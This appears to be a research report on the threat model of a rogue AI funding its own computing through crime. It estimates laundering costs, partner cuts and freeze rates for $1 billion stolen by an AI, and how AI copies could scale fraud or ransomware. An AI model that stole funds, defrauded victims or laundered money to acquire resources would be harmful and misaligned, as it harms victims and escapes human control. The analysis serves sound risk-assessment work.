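The largest operators can't spend all of their yearly revenue on equipment. Some of it goes to supplies, labour, bribes, partners, launderers and living costs, and some is lost to cheats and seizures. These shares vary too much between crimes for a single percentage to fit them all. Researchers have worked them out in most detail for cocaine.

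### Cocaine in 2009

*Estimating illicit financial flows resulting from drug trafficking* (Pietschmann and Walker, 2011), UNODC's study of the 2009 market, estimates that traffickers made a gross profit of $84 billion. This is $85 billion in retail sales minus about $1 billion in production costs. Street sellers made about $54 billion of the profit, and smugglers and wholesalers made about $30 billion. The study subtracts only production costs, so traffickers still had to pay for transport, bribes, weapons and wages out of the $84 billion.

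To estimate how much traffickers could launder, Pietschmann and Walker assumed that each one lives like an average resident of his country and launders whatever he earns beyond that. They set living costs at GDP per person minus savings. In symbols:

*money available for laundering = Σ max(income − living costs, 0)*

The sum covers all traffickers, but traffickers who earn less than their living costs add nothing to it. Suppose ten dealers earn $300,000 in total and each needs $40,000 to live on. If they earn $30,000 each, none of them has money to launder. If nine earn $10,000 each and the tenth earns $210,000, the tenth has $170,000 to launder, or 57 percent of the group's income.

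The calculation depends on the number of traffickers, which nobody knows. Pietschmann and Walker estimated that American police arrested about 12 percent of the country's regular cocaine users in 2009. They assumed that police arrested the same share of traffickers, which gave a total of 757,000. Another researcher had put the number at more than a million.

About 680,000 of the 757,000 were street sellers, who made an average of $38,400, less than the $41,300 assumed for living costs. If they had all earned the same, they would have had nothing to launder. To account for inequality, Pietschmann and Walker assumed that profits were distributed among traffickers in the same way as the sizes of cocaine seizures, with many small and a few very large. On that assumption, 24 percent of street sellers earned more than their living costs, and their surplus came to 51 percent of American retail profits.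 Wholesalers averaged $116,700, and their surplus was 90 percent of their profits.

The worldwide figures were 46 percent for retail and 92 percent for wholesale. The wholesale figure is higher because wholesale profits go to far fewer people, and living costs use up most or all of a small income but very little of a large one. Together the two levels had about $53 billion available for laundering.

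The $53 billion figure probably overstates what traffickers could invest. It doesn't subtract their business expenses or the launderers' fees, and it assumes that rich criminals live modestly. In the model, Britain's fiftieth-largest cocaine wholesaler earns $4.7 million a year and spends about $31,000 on himself. Estimating incomes from seizures is also doubtful, because several people may own a large shipment. If shared ownership is common, incomes are more equal than the model assumes, and living costs take a larger share of them.

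The study's last estimate is that $26 billion of the $53 billion laundered left the country where traffickers made it. They laundered the rest at home, where they could invest it just as well, so the drop from $53 billion to $26 billion is not a further cost. The split depends heavily on how much the gravity model assumes distance deters launderers. Raising the exponent on distance from 1 to 1.3 cuts the amount leaving to $11 billion, and lowering it to 0.7 raises it to $42 billion.

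### A gang's accounts

Wages are easier to see in the accounts of a single gang. The economist Steven Levitt and the sociologist Sudhir Venkatesh obtained four years of records from a Chicago gang that sold crack cocaine. Pietschmann and Walker reproduce the monthly averages for the third year, around 1990.

| Item | Dollars a month |
|---|---|
| Revenue from drug sales, members' dues and extortion | 32,000 |
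| Wholesale cocaine | 5,000 |
| Payments to the parent organisation | 5,000 |
| Hired fighters and weapons | 1,600 |
| Funerals, support for victims' families and other costs | 2,400 |
| Wages of street sellers | 7,400 |
| Wages of three officers | 2,100 |
| Leader's income | 8,500 |

The leader kept 27 percent of revenue and paid his living expenses from it. His street sellers earned about $3.30 an hour, less than the minimum wage, and most also had legal jobs. Pietschmann and Walker calculate that only about 120 of the parent organisation's roughly 5,400 paid members earned enough to have anything to launder. These were the local leaders and those above them.

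Levitt and Venkatesh (2000), in *An Economic Analysis of a Drug-Selling Gang's Finances*, found that members earned slightly more on average than they could have earned lawfully, but not enough to make up for the danger. They stayed mainly because they hoped to become rich later. The gang repeatedly fought wars with its rivals and sometimes sold crack for less than it cost to supply.

The wages and the leader's income add up to 56 percent of revenue. An operator that needed no staff and had no personal spending could in principle keep all of that, but selling crack requires people to hand it over. The saving is more realistic in online fraud, where most of the work is conversation.

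Gang wages also vary by place. Rodgers (2017), in *Why do drug dealers still live with their moms?*, found that people involved in drug dealing in Managua earned much more than the local median wage, partly because the trade there was less centralised. An AI would save more by replacing these workers than by replacing Chicago's street sellers, whose wages were already very low.

### Paying people to take risks

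A drug that costs $1 billion to produce can sell for $85 billion. In a 1986 essay, *Risks and Prices*, Peter Reuter and Mark Kleiman, another drug policy researcher, explained most of the difference as payment for risk. Drug sellers can go to prison, get hurt or lose their stock, and they want compensation for this.

Suppose a courier would carry a lawful parcel for $500. If the parcel contains cocaine, he has a 5 percent chance of spending four years in prison, and he wants $50,000 for each year he expects to lose. That expected loss is 0.2 years, so he asks for another $10,000, which brings his fee to $10,500. About 95 percent of the fee is payment for risk. The fee is a real cost to the smuggler, even though a calculation like UNODC's would count it as part of gross profit.

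An AI system can't go to prison, so it could keep this payment whenever it did the risky work itself. But the people it hired would still risk prison and charge for that risk. The advantage would also shrink if many AI systems entered the same trade, because sellers who accept less for the risk can undercut the others.

In fraud, by contrast, greater risk raises what accomplices and launderers charge but not what victims pay.

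### Partners and cheats

Ransomware groups often split the work between developers, who write the software and run the website where victims pay, and affiliates, who break into the victims' networks. American prosecutors say the developers of LockBit, one of the most active groups of the early 2020s, took 20 percent of each ransom and left the rest to affiliates. According to an indictment made public in 2024, victims paid at least $500 million, of which LockBit's alleged administrator, Dmitry Khoroshev, received at least $100 million.

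Other groups used a sliding scale. DarkSide's developers reportedly took 25 percent of ransoms below $500,000 and 10 percent of those above $5 million. The American company Colonial Pipeline paid 75 bitcoin after a DarkSide affiliate attacked it in 2021. The FBI later seized 63.7 of them, or 85 percent, which was probably the affiliate's share.

A group's total therefore overstates what any one member receives. If LockBit's split applied to Akira, the highest-earning group of 2025, the developers would have received $30 million of its $150 million, and the affiliates would have shared the rest. An AI that could both write the software and carry out the attacks might keep all the revenue. This is perhaps its clearest advantage in ransomware, where all the main jobs can be done remotely.

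If an AI did need partners, they might cheat it. In March 2024 an affiliate of the ransomware group ALPHV complained that the group's developers had kept an entire ransom of about $22 million, paid after an attack on Change Healthcare, an American company that processes medical payments. Criminals can't sue a partner who does this. Human gangs can threaten violence instead, but an AI would find that harder without hiring someone.

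Online laundering markets have a partial substitute for courts. According to a Chainalysis study republished by Asia Times, "guarantee platforms", which advertise mainly through Telegram, hold a customer's money until the launderer has done the job, and customers leave reviews. This would suit an AI, because it could build up a record as a reliable customer without meeting anyone. But the platform could still disappear with the money it was holding.

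### What laundering costs

Chainalysis found that some launderers buy cryptocurrency openly described as stolen and resell it for 10 to 20 percent less than the normal price. Part of the discount compensates buyers for the chance that someone will freeze the coins. A buyer who pays 85 cents for each dollar of coins breaks even if he loses 15 percent of them. He also wants a profit and compensation for the legal risk, so he presumably expects to lose less than 15 percent.

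These prices cover only the exchange of tainted coins. An operator that needs money in a bank must also pay for accounts in other people's names. Chainalysis describes brokers who recruit people to rent out their bank accounts and warn in advertisements that the account holders will bear all the legal consequences. Other groups organise "motorcades" of money mules, people who pass money through their own accounts or collect it as cash. In one advertisement, the surcharge for a long journey is 30,000 yuan (about $4,220), and same-day jobs depend on whether anyone is available.

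Exchanging coins is much faster. By the end of 2025, services dealing in stolen coins were clearing transfers of more than $10,000 in an average of 1.6 minutes. A customer enters an amount and a destination, and software completes the transfer. An AI could use such a service as easily as a person could, but it would still depend on people for the slower step of moving the money into banks.

### How much launderers can handle

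Chainalysis estimates that launderers received at least $82 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, up from $10 billion in 2020 (Insurance Journal, 2026). Chinese-language networks handled $16.1 billion of the 2025 total, with nearly 1,800 active wallets.

The $82 billion is more than the roughly $50 billion that Chainalysis found going to illicit addresses other than those of sanctioned entities. Some of the difference probably came from sanctioned entities, and some from crimes committed offline. The total may also count the same coins more than once as they pass between services. It is a better measure of launderers' activity than of the new criminal money they receive.

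Estimates for the Chinese-language networks differ even more. An advisory published by the Senate Banking Committee cites both Chainalysis's estimate of $16 billion and TRM Labs' estimate of more than $100 billion. The companies may be counting different services, and the gap is too wide to treat either figure as a firm limit on capacity.

On the smaller estimate, the networks processed about $44 million a day. Laundering $1 billion would take up their entire business for 23 days, or a tenth of it for more than seven months. On TRM's estimate, a tenth of their business would handle $1 billion in about five weeks.

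But laundering capacity can grow quickly. The services that deal in stolen coins took 236 days to process their first billion dollars, whereas money mules took 1,277. Tom Keatinge of the Royal United Services Institute, a British research organisation, told Chainalysis that much of the money behind the networks comes from wealthy people evading China's limits on sending money abroad. Launderers can supply these people with criminals' money that is already outside the country. If he is right, the capacity available to a thief depends partly on how many people want to move savings out of China.

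### Seizures and freezes

Pietschmann and Walker found that authorities seize or freeze less than 1 percent of the criminal money laundered through the financial system, and probably about 0.2 percent. In 2009, 0.2 percent would have been roughly $3 billion of the $1.6 trillion available for laundering.

Some recent seizures and freezes have been much larger. The bitcoin that the American government holds from the Prince Group case was worth about $15 billion, and issuers and others froze $2.7 billion, or 42 percent, of the $6.4 billion that thieves took from Binance in October 2026. But even $15 billion is about 0.4 percent of the $3.5 trillion that UNODC's percentage implies today, which is above the usual yearly rate but still well below 1 percent.

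The worldwide rate is low largely because nobody identifies most criminal money in time to stop it. Similarly, in cases of reported fraud, banks froze 59 percent of the money the FBI asked them about in 2025, but those requests covered less than 6 percent of reported losses. A large theft from an exchange is visible within minutes, so the thief should expect to lose a far larger share than the worldwide average.

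The risk also depends on the kind of coin, as the 4 percent frozen after the Bybit theft showed. Chainalysis suggests that scammers are using ordinary exchanges less because exchanges can freeze funds. They have turned partly to the Chinese-language networks, which now launder more than 10 percent of the money stolen in fake investment schemes.

Drug traffickers can absorb losses that a thief can't. Pietschmann and Walker estimate that police seized about 505 tons of pure cocaine in 2009, more than the 440 tons users consumed. The seizures cost traffickers only about $7 billion, because police made many of them near the source, where cocaine is cheap. A trafficker who lost a kilogram in the Andes could replace it for about $2,200, although it would have sold for about $84,000 wholesale in western Europe. A thief whose coins are frozen loses their full value and has to steal again to replace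 them.

### From $1 billion stolen to money for equipment

The table tracks $1 billion in cryptocurrency that an AI system steals from an exchange. Each percentage applies to what is left after the row above. The first two rows use observed cases or prices. The low case for partners uses the share taken by LockBit's developers, and every other figure is a guess.

| Deduction | Low case | Left | High case | Left |
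|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freezes soon after the theft | 42% | $580 million | 4% | $960 million |
| Discount on stolen coins | 20% | $464 million | 10% | $864 million |
| Partners' shares | 20% | $371 million | 5% | $821 million |
| Cheating by launderers and later seizures | 15% | $316 million | 2% | $804 million |
| Bank accounts, front companies and bribes | 15% | $268 million | 5% | $764 million |

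The operator ends up with about $270 million to $760 million to spend on equipment. The freeze rate, in the first row, affects this total most. If the low case used the high case's 4 percent rate, the operator would have $444 million.

The last row is especially uncertain. Pietschmann and Walker note that people investing criminal money are likely to choose investments with a low risk of detection over those with the highest return. For an AI buying chips, this could mean paying above the market price to a supplier who asks few questions. Bribes may cost little by comparison. Truong My Lan paid a bank inspector about $5 million, or 0.04% of the $12.5 billion she embezzled.

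A human group would also have to live on the money. If its members spent the 8 percent that UNODC's model implies for cocaine wholesalers, they would have between $247 million and $703 million left, only slightly less than the AI. Consuming nothing therefore gives an AI little advantage over a small group of hackers who steal a very large sum.

The advantage is greater in frauds that need many workers. In the invented fraud on the retired teacher, the callers' wages and the organiser's living costs took $35 of the $90 that the criminals received. An AI doing the same work would have kept up to $65 instead of $30, before paying for computing. That cost would continue even in months when no fraud succeeded.

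The AI would still have to pay the seller of the telephone numbers, and the launderer would still charge his $10, because he has to pay his mules and risks prison. The AI could try to save that fee by laundering the money itself, but it would then have to recruit the mules.

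## What limits criminal income

An AI system that does its own work saves on wages. The argument that crime could fund a takeover assumes a much larger gain, from running extra copies of the system to commit more crimes. But extra copies add much income only where crime is limited by a shortage of labour, rather than of victims or ways to collect the money.

### A model with three limits

A fraud gang's yearly income depends on how many victims its workers can handle, how many people within reach would pay, and how much of the money gets through:

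*income = min(L × h, V) × T × (1 − e)*

*L* is the number of workers, and *h* is the number of victims each can handle in a year. *V* is the number of people within reach who would pay, *T* is the average payment, and *e* is the fraction of the money that banks and police stop. "Min" means the smaller of the two quantities in brackets.

Suppose a gang has 100 workers who each handle 10 victims a year, and each victim pays $10,000. An AI system then enters the same trade with 10,000 copies, each as productive as one worker. Complaints rise, so banks stop more of the money. The result depends on how many people would pay:

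| | Human gang | AI, few victims | AI, more victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers or copies | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Victims they could handle | 1,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| People who would pay | 2,500 | 2,500 | 12,500 |
| Money stopped | 10% | 28% | 28% |
| Income | $9 million | $18 million | $90 million |

Labour grows a hundredfold in both AI cases, but income doubles in the first and grows tenfold in the second. Most of the 10,000 copies are unnecessary in both cases, since 250 could handle the 2,500 victims in the first and 1,250 could handle the 12,500 in the second. At Segerie's illustrative rate of $1 an hour, a copy costs $8,760 a year, and all 10,000 would cost about $88 million. That is nearly five times the income in the first case and almost all of it in the second, so a sensible operator would run far fewer copies.

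Real markets have no such sharp cut-off. Criminals approach the easiest victims first, and each extra worker brings in a little less than the one before. An exponent describes this more smoothly:

*growth in income = (growth in labour)^a*

If *a* is 1, income grows in proportion to labour. If a hundredfold increase in labour only doubles income, *a* is 0.15, and doubling the number of copies would raise income by 11 percent. If the same increase in labour raises income tenfold, *a* is 0.5, and doubling the number of copies would raise income by 41 percent.

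### Where labour runs short

Some criminals use human trafficking to get workers. Security Boulevard's *Cyber Fraud Cost Americans $17 Billion in 2025, AI Scams Make List* describes industrial-scale compounds near the borders of Myanmar, Laos and Cambodia, where gangs force trafficked people to run romance and investment frauds. *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven* (2026), given to a US Senate committee by Chainalysis's head of cyber threat intelligence, puts the number of trafficking victims in the compounds in the hundreds of thousands.

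Chainalysis expects to find that cryptocurrency scams took in $17 billion in 2025. If 300,000 captives in scam compounds had brought in all of it, each would have accounted for about $57,000. The true average could be lower, because many scams don't use compounds, or higher, because the compounds also take ordinary money. An AI copy running all year at $1 an hour would cost about $8,760, less than a sixth of the $57,000.

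One more worker could bring in more or less than the average. The gangs' willingness to house and guard more captives suggests that each additional one still brings in more than he costs, although gangs can also make money from captives through ransoms. Chainalysis traced a ransom that one captive at the KK Park compound in Myanmar had paid to a wallet that also held hundreds of millions of dollars from scams.

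Burns Koven also reports that since about 2022, payments to these investment frauds have dropped noticeably during the week of Chinese New Year. She takes this as evidence that the criminals are in East and Southeast Asia. It also suggests that the income depends on the criminals being at work, since most victims elsewhere have no holiday that week. But some victims may pay a week later, and the launderers may be on holiday too.

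Labour costs may also explain why so many scam emails tell absurd stories about West African riches. Sending an email costs almost nothing, but Popular Science's *Those Nigerian Scam Emails Spin an Outrageous Yarn for a Reason* explains that pursuing each target takes time and effort. According to Herley's *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?*, a story that repels all but the most gullible saves the scammer from long conversations with people who will never pay.

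Herley treats this as a problem of classification, like a medical test that must find the sick without alarming the healthy. In simplified form:

*profit = N × [d × t × (G − C) − (1 − d) × f × C]*

A fraction *d* of the *N* recipients would eventually pay. A fraction *t* of those people reply, as does a fraction *f* of everyone else. Each victim pays *G*, and each conversation costs *C*.

Suppose a scammer writes to a million people, 100 of whom would eventually pay $2,000 each. A plausible story draws replies from 90 of those 100 and from 1 percent of everyone else. A far-fetched story draws replies from 50 of the 100 and from 0.05 percent of everyone else.

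| Story | Conversations | Takings | Profit at $20 a conversation | Profit at 20 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 10,089 | $180,000 | −$21,780 | $177,982 |
| Far-fetched | 550 | $100,000 | $89,000 | $99,890 |

If the cost of a conversation falls from $20 to 20 cents, it becomes more profitable for a scammer to tell a plausible story than a far-fetched one. After switching, he holds 18 times as many conversations but takes in only 1.8 times as much money, because the far-fetched story was already reaching half the people who would ever pay. His revenue therefore grows as the number of conversations raised to a power of about 0.2.

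Cheap labour would help more in frauds that work on very few people. Herley finds that a tenfold fall in the density of victims can cut the number a scammer finds a thousandfold, because most are no longer worth looking for. When victims are rare, the scammer needs to pick them out accurately to make a profit, but he can learn to do that only by finding many of them. An AI operator that could afford a great many failed conversations might overcome this problem.

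Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* points out a weakness in Herley's explanation, which is that he has no data on which emails succeed. Beginners with little money may send most of the absurd ones, copying a format that once worked, while a few scammers with better stories earn more. This objection concerns why scammers write as they do and doesn't affect the arithmetic. Anyone who has to spend time or money on each conversation faces the same trade-off.

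### Where buyers run short

Spam was almost entirely automatic long before language models. In the spring of 2008, researchers took control of part of Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent junk email. They redirected the links in its messages to harmless copies of the advertised websites and measured the response. One campaign advertised an online pharmacy for 26 days.

| Stage | Number |
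|---|---|
| Messages sent | 347.6 million |
| Messages that mail servers accepted (estimate) | 82.7 million |
| Visits to the website | 10,522 |
| Attempts to buy | 28 |

Researchers studying spam from the Storm botnet recorded 28 attempted purchases, or one for every 12.4 million messages. These orders would have brought in about $2,700. The researchers saw only about 1.5 percent of Storm's traffic. Scaling up from that sample, they estimated that the whole campaign could earn roughly $3.5 million a year if it ran continuously, but they warned that it was dangerous to extrapolate from 28 purchases.

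Sending each spam message took no human work, so more labour would not have helped. Filters and blocklists stopped most of the spam, and sending more of it drew more attention. About four-fifths of the hijacked computers that sent delivery reports appeared on one widely used blocklist. Those added after they had started sending were typically added within an hour and a half. Only 0.3 percent of the people who reached the pharmacy site tried to buy anything, but 8 percent of visitors to a fake greeting-card site downloaded and ran the harmless program it offered.

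Sending the pharmacy emails at the going rate, a little under $80 per million, would have cost about ten times what they earned. Only someone who already controlled the network could have made money. An AI could write a different message for each recipient and might persuade many more people, but that advantage would come from its persuasiveness rather than from the number of copies running.

Drug sales are also limited by the number of buyers rather than the number of workers. The Chicago gang whose accounts Levitt and Venkatesh studied could hire street sellers for less than the minimum wage. Cocaine was not scarce either, since police seized more of it in 2009 than users consumed. A hundred times as many sellers would mostly have split the same sales.

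Cheaper labour can even reduce a drug market's revenue. If competition among sellers cuts the price by 20 percent and users buy 10 percent more, total revenue falls by 12 percent. It would rise only if users bought over 25 percent more. One seller could still gain by taking customers from the others, but little of this work can be done remotely.

### Getting paid

Spammers who found buyers still had to collect the money. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) builds on a 2011 study by some of the same researchers, who bought spam-advertised goods to see which banks processed the payments. They found that just three banks served the sites behind more than 95 percent of the spam.

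A seller could replace a blocked web address within minutes for a few dollars, but replacing a bank account took weeks. Banks that accepted these risky customers commonly held 10 percent of the seller's revenue for 90 to 180 days in case buyers demanded refunds. A seller with revenue of $1 million a month could have as much as $600,000 tied up, and could lose all of it if the bank closed the account.

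McCoy and colleagues followed 40 sales programmes for two years while brand owners and card companies tried to close the programmes' accounts. A concentrated campaign against counterfeit software sellers devastated their credit card sales. Less careful efforts against online pharmacies did less damage, but some programmes still shut down, and others turned to riskier ways of taking payment and completed fewer orders.

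vDOS sold attacks that flood a website with traffic until it stops working, and took in more than $42,000 a month at its height in 2015. Researchers posed as customers to identify the PayPal accounts of almost a dozen such services, and PayPal seized the accounts. According to PYMNTS, vDOS's income then fell to just over $20,000 a month. It had also accepted bitcoin, which may be why some income remained.

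Cryptocurrency has loosened this limit since then. Chinese-language laundering networks have handled about a fifth of illicit cryptocurrency over the past five years, Bloomberg Government reports, so they are much less dominant than the three banks were. Some individual services are still very large. TRM Labs found that Huione Group, a Cambodian conglomerate, received more than $39.6 billion in 2025. The US government cut Huione off from the American financial system, and Telegram removed some of its accounts. But Burns Koven says the vendors who used its marketplace moved to other platforms and continued with little interruption.

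An AI operator would get paid more easily than a spammer did in 2011, but it would still lose money to asset freezes and fees.

### Ransomware: more attacks, no more money

More ransomware attacks did not bring criminals more income in 2025. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* reports that the number of attacks gangs claimed rose by 50 percent, while Chainalysis found about $820 million in payments for the year.

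The table combines Chainalysis's payment totals with estimates of the share of victims who pay. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* reports Chainalysis's estimates of that share. The other estimates come from two security companies, Coveware and Check Point. Coveware's are reported in ThaiCERT's *New data shows organisations worldwide are refusing to pay ransomware demands* (2025), and Check Point's are in its *The State of Ransomware Q2 2026* (2026).

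| Year | Payments | Share paying, Chainalysis | Share paying, other counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | – | – | 85% (Check Point) |
| 2022 | – | 78.9% | – |
| 2023 | – | 72.2% | – |
| 2024 | $892 million; first estimate $813 million | 63.8% | 28% in the first quarter (Coveware) |
| 2025 | $820 million, first estimate | 28.8% | 23% in the third quarter (Coveware) |
| 2026 | – | – | About 23%, in the second-quarter report (Check Point) |

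Chainalysis expects to revise its figure for 2025 ransomware payments to about $900 million, so the apparent 8 percent fall will probably disappear. Payments were still somewhat lower than in 2020 and 2021, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%*.

Estimates of the share of victims who pay are less reliable than estimates of the amount paid. Chainalysis estimates that 63.8 percent of victims paid in 2024, while Coveware reports 28 percent for early that year. Coveware counts only cases its own staff handled, and organisations that hire specialists may be better able to refuse. Chainalysis would need a count of all victims, and gangs can exaggerate their claims or conceal victims who pay. Both series fall, but the sudden halving in 2025 may partly reflect how analysts count victims.

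Taking Chainalysis's figures as they stand, one can work out what happened to the size of ransoms:

*total payments = attacks × share paying × average payment*

Attacks rose by half and the share of victims who paid fell by more than half, so the number of payments fell by about a third. To keep the total steady, the average payment must have risen by roughly a third to a half. Computing reports that the median payment rose much more, from about $13,000 to nearly $60,000, which suggests that many small payments disappeared.

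Police action is one explanation for the falling share. Coveware's *Ransomware Quarterly Reports* says that the partnerships between developers and affiliates have not recovered from police operations, and that novices have moved in. A victim pays for a promise to unlock files or delete stolen ones, and a new gang has no record of keeping one. But police have not reduced the number of attacks. NSB Cyber's *Frontline Insights* (2026) counted 2,074 claimed victims in the second quarter of 2026, 44.6 percent more than a year earlier.

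Better backups also limit criminal income. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a survey of 2,158 organisations hit by ransomware, found that 66 percent of those whose data was encrypted used backups to restore it, up 12 percentage points. The median payment fell from $1 million to $769,000. Even the lower figure is far above Computing's figure of nearly $60,000, which also suggests that these sources cover different victims.

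Backups can't fully explain why victims don't pay, because they don't help when a criminal steals files and threatens to publish them. Yet TechRadar's *The end of ransomware?* reports that only 19 percent of Coveware's clients paid in cases of pure data theft, compared with 23 percent overall. ThaiCERT says that police have been advising victims to refuse, and Infosecurity Magazine lists closer attention from regulators among Chainalysis's reasons why victims don't pay.

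None of these sources separates the effects of backups, victims' refusal to pay, and police action. Backups and refusal seem the better explanation, since payment rates have fallen since 2019 even as attacks have increased. Police action probably helped by breaking up gangs that victims had learned to deal with.

Criminals have adapted by looking for victims with more to hide. In the second quarter of 2026, a group called Silent Ransom stole confidential records from law firms and threatened to release them. Its campaign helped raise the average payment to $1.88 million, up 176 percent in three months, while the median halved to $150,000, according to Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026). A few very large payments can therefore replace many small ones, but the number of law firms with secrets and money is limited.

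Income might have fallen sharply in 2025 if the gangs had not attacked more organisations, so the year's figures do not prove that extra attacks earn nothing. Still, an AI operator that entered this market with a thousand extra copies would be adding capacity to carry out attacks, which criminals already have in growing supply.

### What AI has changed so far

The FBI first counted complaints involving AI in its report on 2025. It recorded 22,364, with losses of almost $893 million, according to Security Boulevard. These made up 2.2 percent of all complaints to the FBI's online crime centre and 4.3 percent of the losses.

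The average loss in the AI complaints was about $39,900, nearly twice the average for all complaints, but the difference may reflect the type of fraud rather than the use of AI. Investment frauds averaged $118,500 whether or not they used AI, so if they made up a third of the AI complaints, they could account for the whole average. The number of complaints also understates how often fraudsters use AI, because victims can't report AI they never noticed. Some of the reported frauds would have succeeded without AI.

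Chainalysis has compared the income of scams that do and don't pay vendors of AI tools. It looked for cryptocurrency payments from scams to mostly Chinese-language sellers of face-swapping software, deepfakes and language models. Burns Koven gives the results:

| | Scams linked to AI vendors | Other scams |
|---|---|---|
| Average income per operation | $3.2 million | $719,000 |
| Median income per day | $4,838 | $518 |
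| Average payments received per day | 35.1 | 3.89 |

Scams linked to AI vendors had about nine times the daily income of other scams and about nine times as many daily payments. Dividing income by payments gives about $138 a payment for the AI-linked scams and $133 for the rest. This calculation is crude because it mixes a median with an average, but it suggests that the AI-linked scams took more payments rather than larger ones, as one would expect if AI replaced labour. Burns Koven interprets the higher transaction volume the same way, though she also thinks AI makes the larger scams more persuasive.

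This gap in earnings would also appear if large gangs were more likely to buy AI tools. Suppose AI has no effect on earnings, and large scams earn $4 million each while small ones earn $500,000. If 77 percent of the scams that buy AI are large, and only 6 percent of the others are, then those that buy AI average $3.2 million and the others $710,000, almost exactly what Chainalysis found.

Another result in the same testimony supports this explanation. Scams that bought phishing kits, which are ready-made sets of fake web pages and messages, took 688 times as much money as regular scams. Those that bought social media accounts in bulk took 238 times as much. The tools alone are very unlikely to account for such large differences, so buying any professional tool seems to be a sign that a gang is professional. But the comparison group includes scams that use free AI tools or pay for AI tools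 by card, which would hide some of AI's real effect.

A better test would follow the same gangs before and after they adopted AI and compare them with similar gangs that did not. The total taken by all cryptocurrency scams is a weaker check. Chainalysis found more than $12 billion in each of the past five years and expects $17 billion for 2025. If AI had made most scammers 4.5 times as productive and victims were plentiful, the total should have grown by much more. Either few scammers used AI effectively, or those who did took victims from those who didn't.

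Small teams can run large operations with AI's help. The Gentlemen, one of the world's three largest ransomware groups, had a core of about nine people and used AI-assisted tools, according to Check Point's account of the group's leaked messages. But a wider network of affiliates did part of the work, and it's unclear from the leak how much AI contributed.

Tests of AI agents on financial software mostly measure whether an agent can complete a task, not how much it could earn. Marino and Juels note that METR has tested whether models can set up a bitcoin wallet as part of its work on self-replication. They argue that the ability to use a blockchain should count as a dangerous capability in its own right, because money makes many other things possible. An agent that passes the wallet test could hold criminal income, but it would still need to find a source of that income.

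Marino and Juels also mention research on agents that exploit flaws in smart contracts. Labour probably is scarce here, because finding a flaw requires examining a great deal of code. But the best targets attract many searchers. A hundred times as many copies of an agent would find the easy flaws sooner, then spend most of their time on contracts that are secure or hold almost no money.

### Whether the limits will hold

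All these limits come from crimes designed around human labour, and cheap AI labour could make other crimes worthwhile. Suppose a fraud takes 15 hours of conversation and the victim has only $200 to lose. A gang that pays $20 an hour loses $100, but an AI that costs $1 an hour makes $185. Ten million such victims would bring in $2 billion a year. People with savings whom scammers now ignore because so few of them can be persuaded would be more profitable. Nobody knows how many of them there are, and this is the best reason to think that past income understates what an AI could collect.

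AI also gives defenders cheap labour. Banks face a version of Herley's problem, because checking a payment costs money and delaying an honest one annoys a customer. Suppose 100 of a million payments are fraudulent, and a bank's software flags 90 of them along with 1 percent of the others. The bank then has 10,089 alarms to investigate, of which fewer than 1 percent are real. If each investigation costs $20, the bank would spend about $202,000. At 20 cents each, it would spend about $2,000 and could afford to flag many more payments. Burns Koven recommends AI for this purpose, but says banks are unsure when they may stop customers from sending their own money.

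Other criminals can buy the same tools and compete for the same victims. In the second AI case above, one operator took $90 million from 12,500 victims. If ten equally capable operators split those victims evenly, each would take $9 million, as much as the original gang took with its 100 workers. Competition would hurt a rogue AI most if it arrived after human gangs had automated their work. An AI much more capable than anything the gangs could use would do better, at least until they caught up.

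Large losses also provoke a response, though often a slow one. Spam sellers had used their network of paid advertisers since at least 2005, but Visa did not tighten its rules for the banks that served them until June 2011. Burns Koven calls today's response to scams "fragmented and reactive". The first operator to find a new kind of crime might therefore have months or years of good income before anyone stopped it. An AI that expanded as fast as it could would probably shorten that period, because a sudden rise in losses is harder to ignore than a gradual one.

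## Criminal income set against computing budgets and the world economy

Criminal income can look large or small beside spending on frontier computing, depending on which figures one compares. Nasdaq Verafin's estimate of $4.4 trillion in illicit funds is about six times what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together plan to invest in 2026. The $2 billion that North Korea's hackers stole in 2025 is about 0.3 percent of that planned investment. Estimating how much computing a criminal could buy requires the prices of chips and the budgets of the companies that use them.

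### What computing costs

At the end of October, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expected their capital expenditure for 2026 to total $720 billion to $740 billion (Fitzgerald, *Follow the CAPEX*, 2026). In January they had forecast about $640 billion. Amazon plans to spend the most, $220 billion, and Meta the least, $135 billion to $145 billion. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) puts the total at close to $750 billion.

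These companies also build for ordinary cloud customers and rent much of their AI capacity to other firms, so their spending reflects the size of the industry more than the cost of one AI system. Individual developers' computing bills are closer to that cost. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its accounts in October before selling shares to the public. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that it spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. Serving customers took $2.38 billion of this, and Tom's Hardware estimates that training, research and internal use took at least $5.93 billion. At that pace, Anthropic spends about $18 billion a year on computing, including about $12 billion for training, research and internal use.

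Developers expect to spend far more in future. OpenAI told investors in February that computing would cost it about $600 billion by 2030, and a July presentation put the cost at $856 billion, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. The brokerage Bernstein added up OpenAI's disclosed contracts and got $614 billion by 2030, below the July figure. ITHome's *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元* reports that Bernstein expects the yearly cost to peak at $184 billion in 2031 if every contract goes ahead as planned.

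Reported totals for Anthropic's computing commitments also differ. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives a lower figure than *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (IBTimes UK), which cites $807 billion from MarketWatch. Anthropic redacted the official total. Some of the contracts run for many years, so none of these figures is a yearly cost.

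The largest data centres cost more than most developers now spend in a year. SpaceX plans to spend $278 billion in 2027 on its Colossus data centres in Tennessee, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. A smaller site with 100,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips would need 12,500 eight-chip servers. Outside China, these servers cost $600,000 to $1.2 million each, so the full set would cost $7.5 billion to $15 billion, not including the building or power supply.

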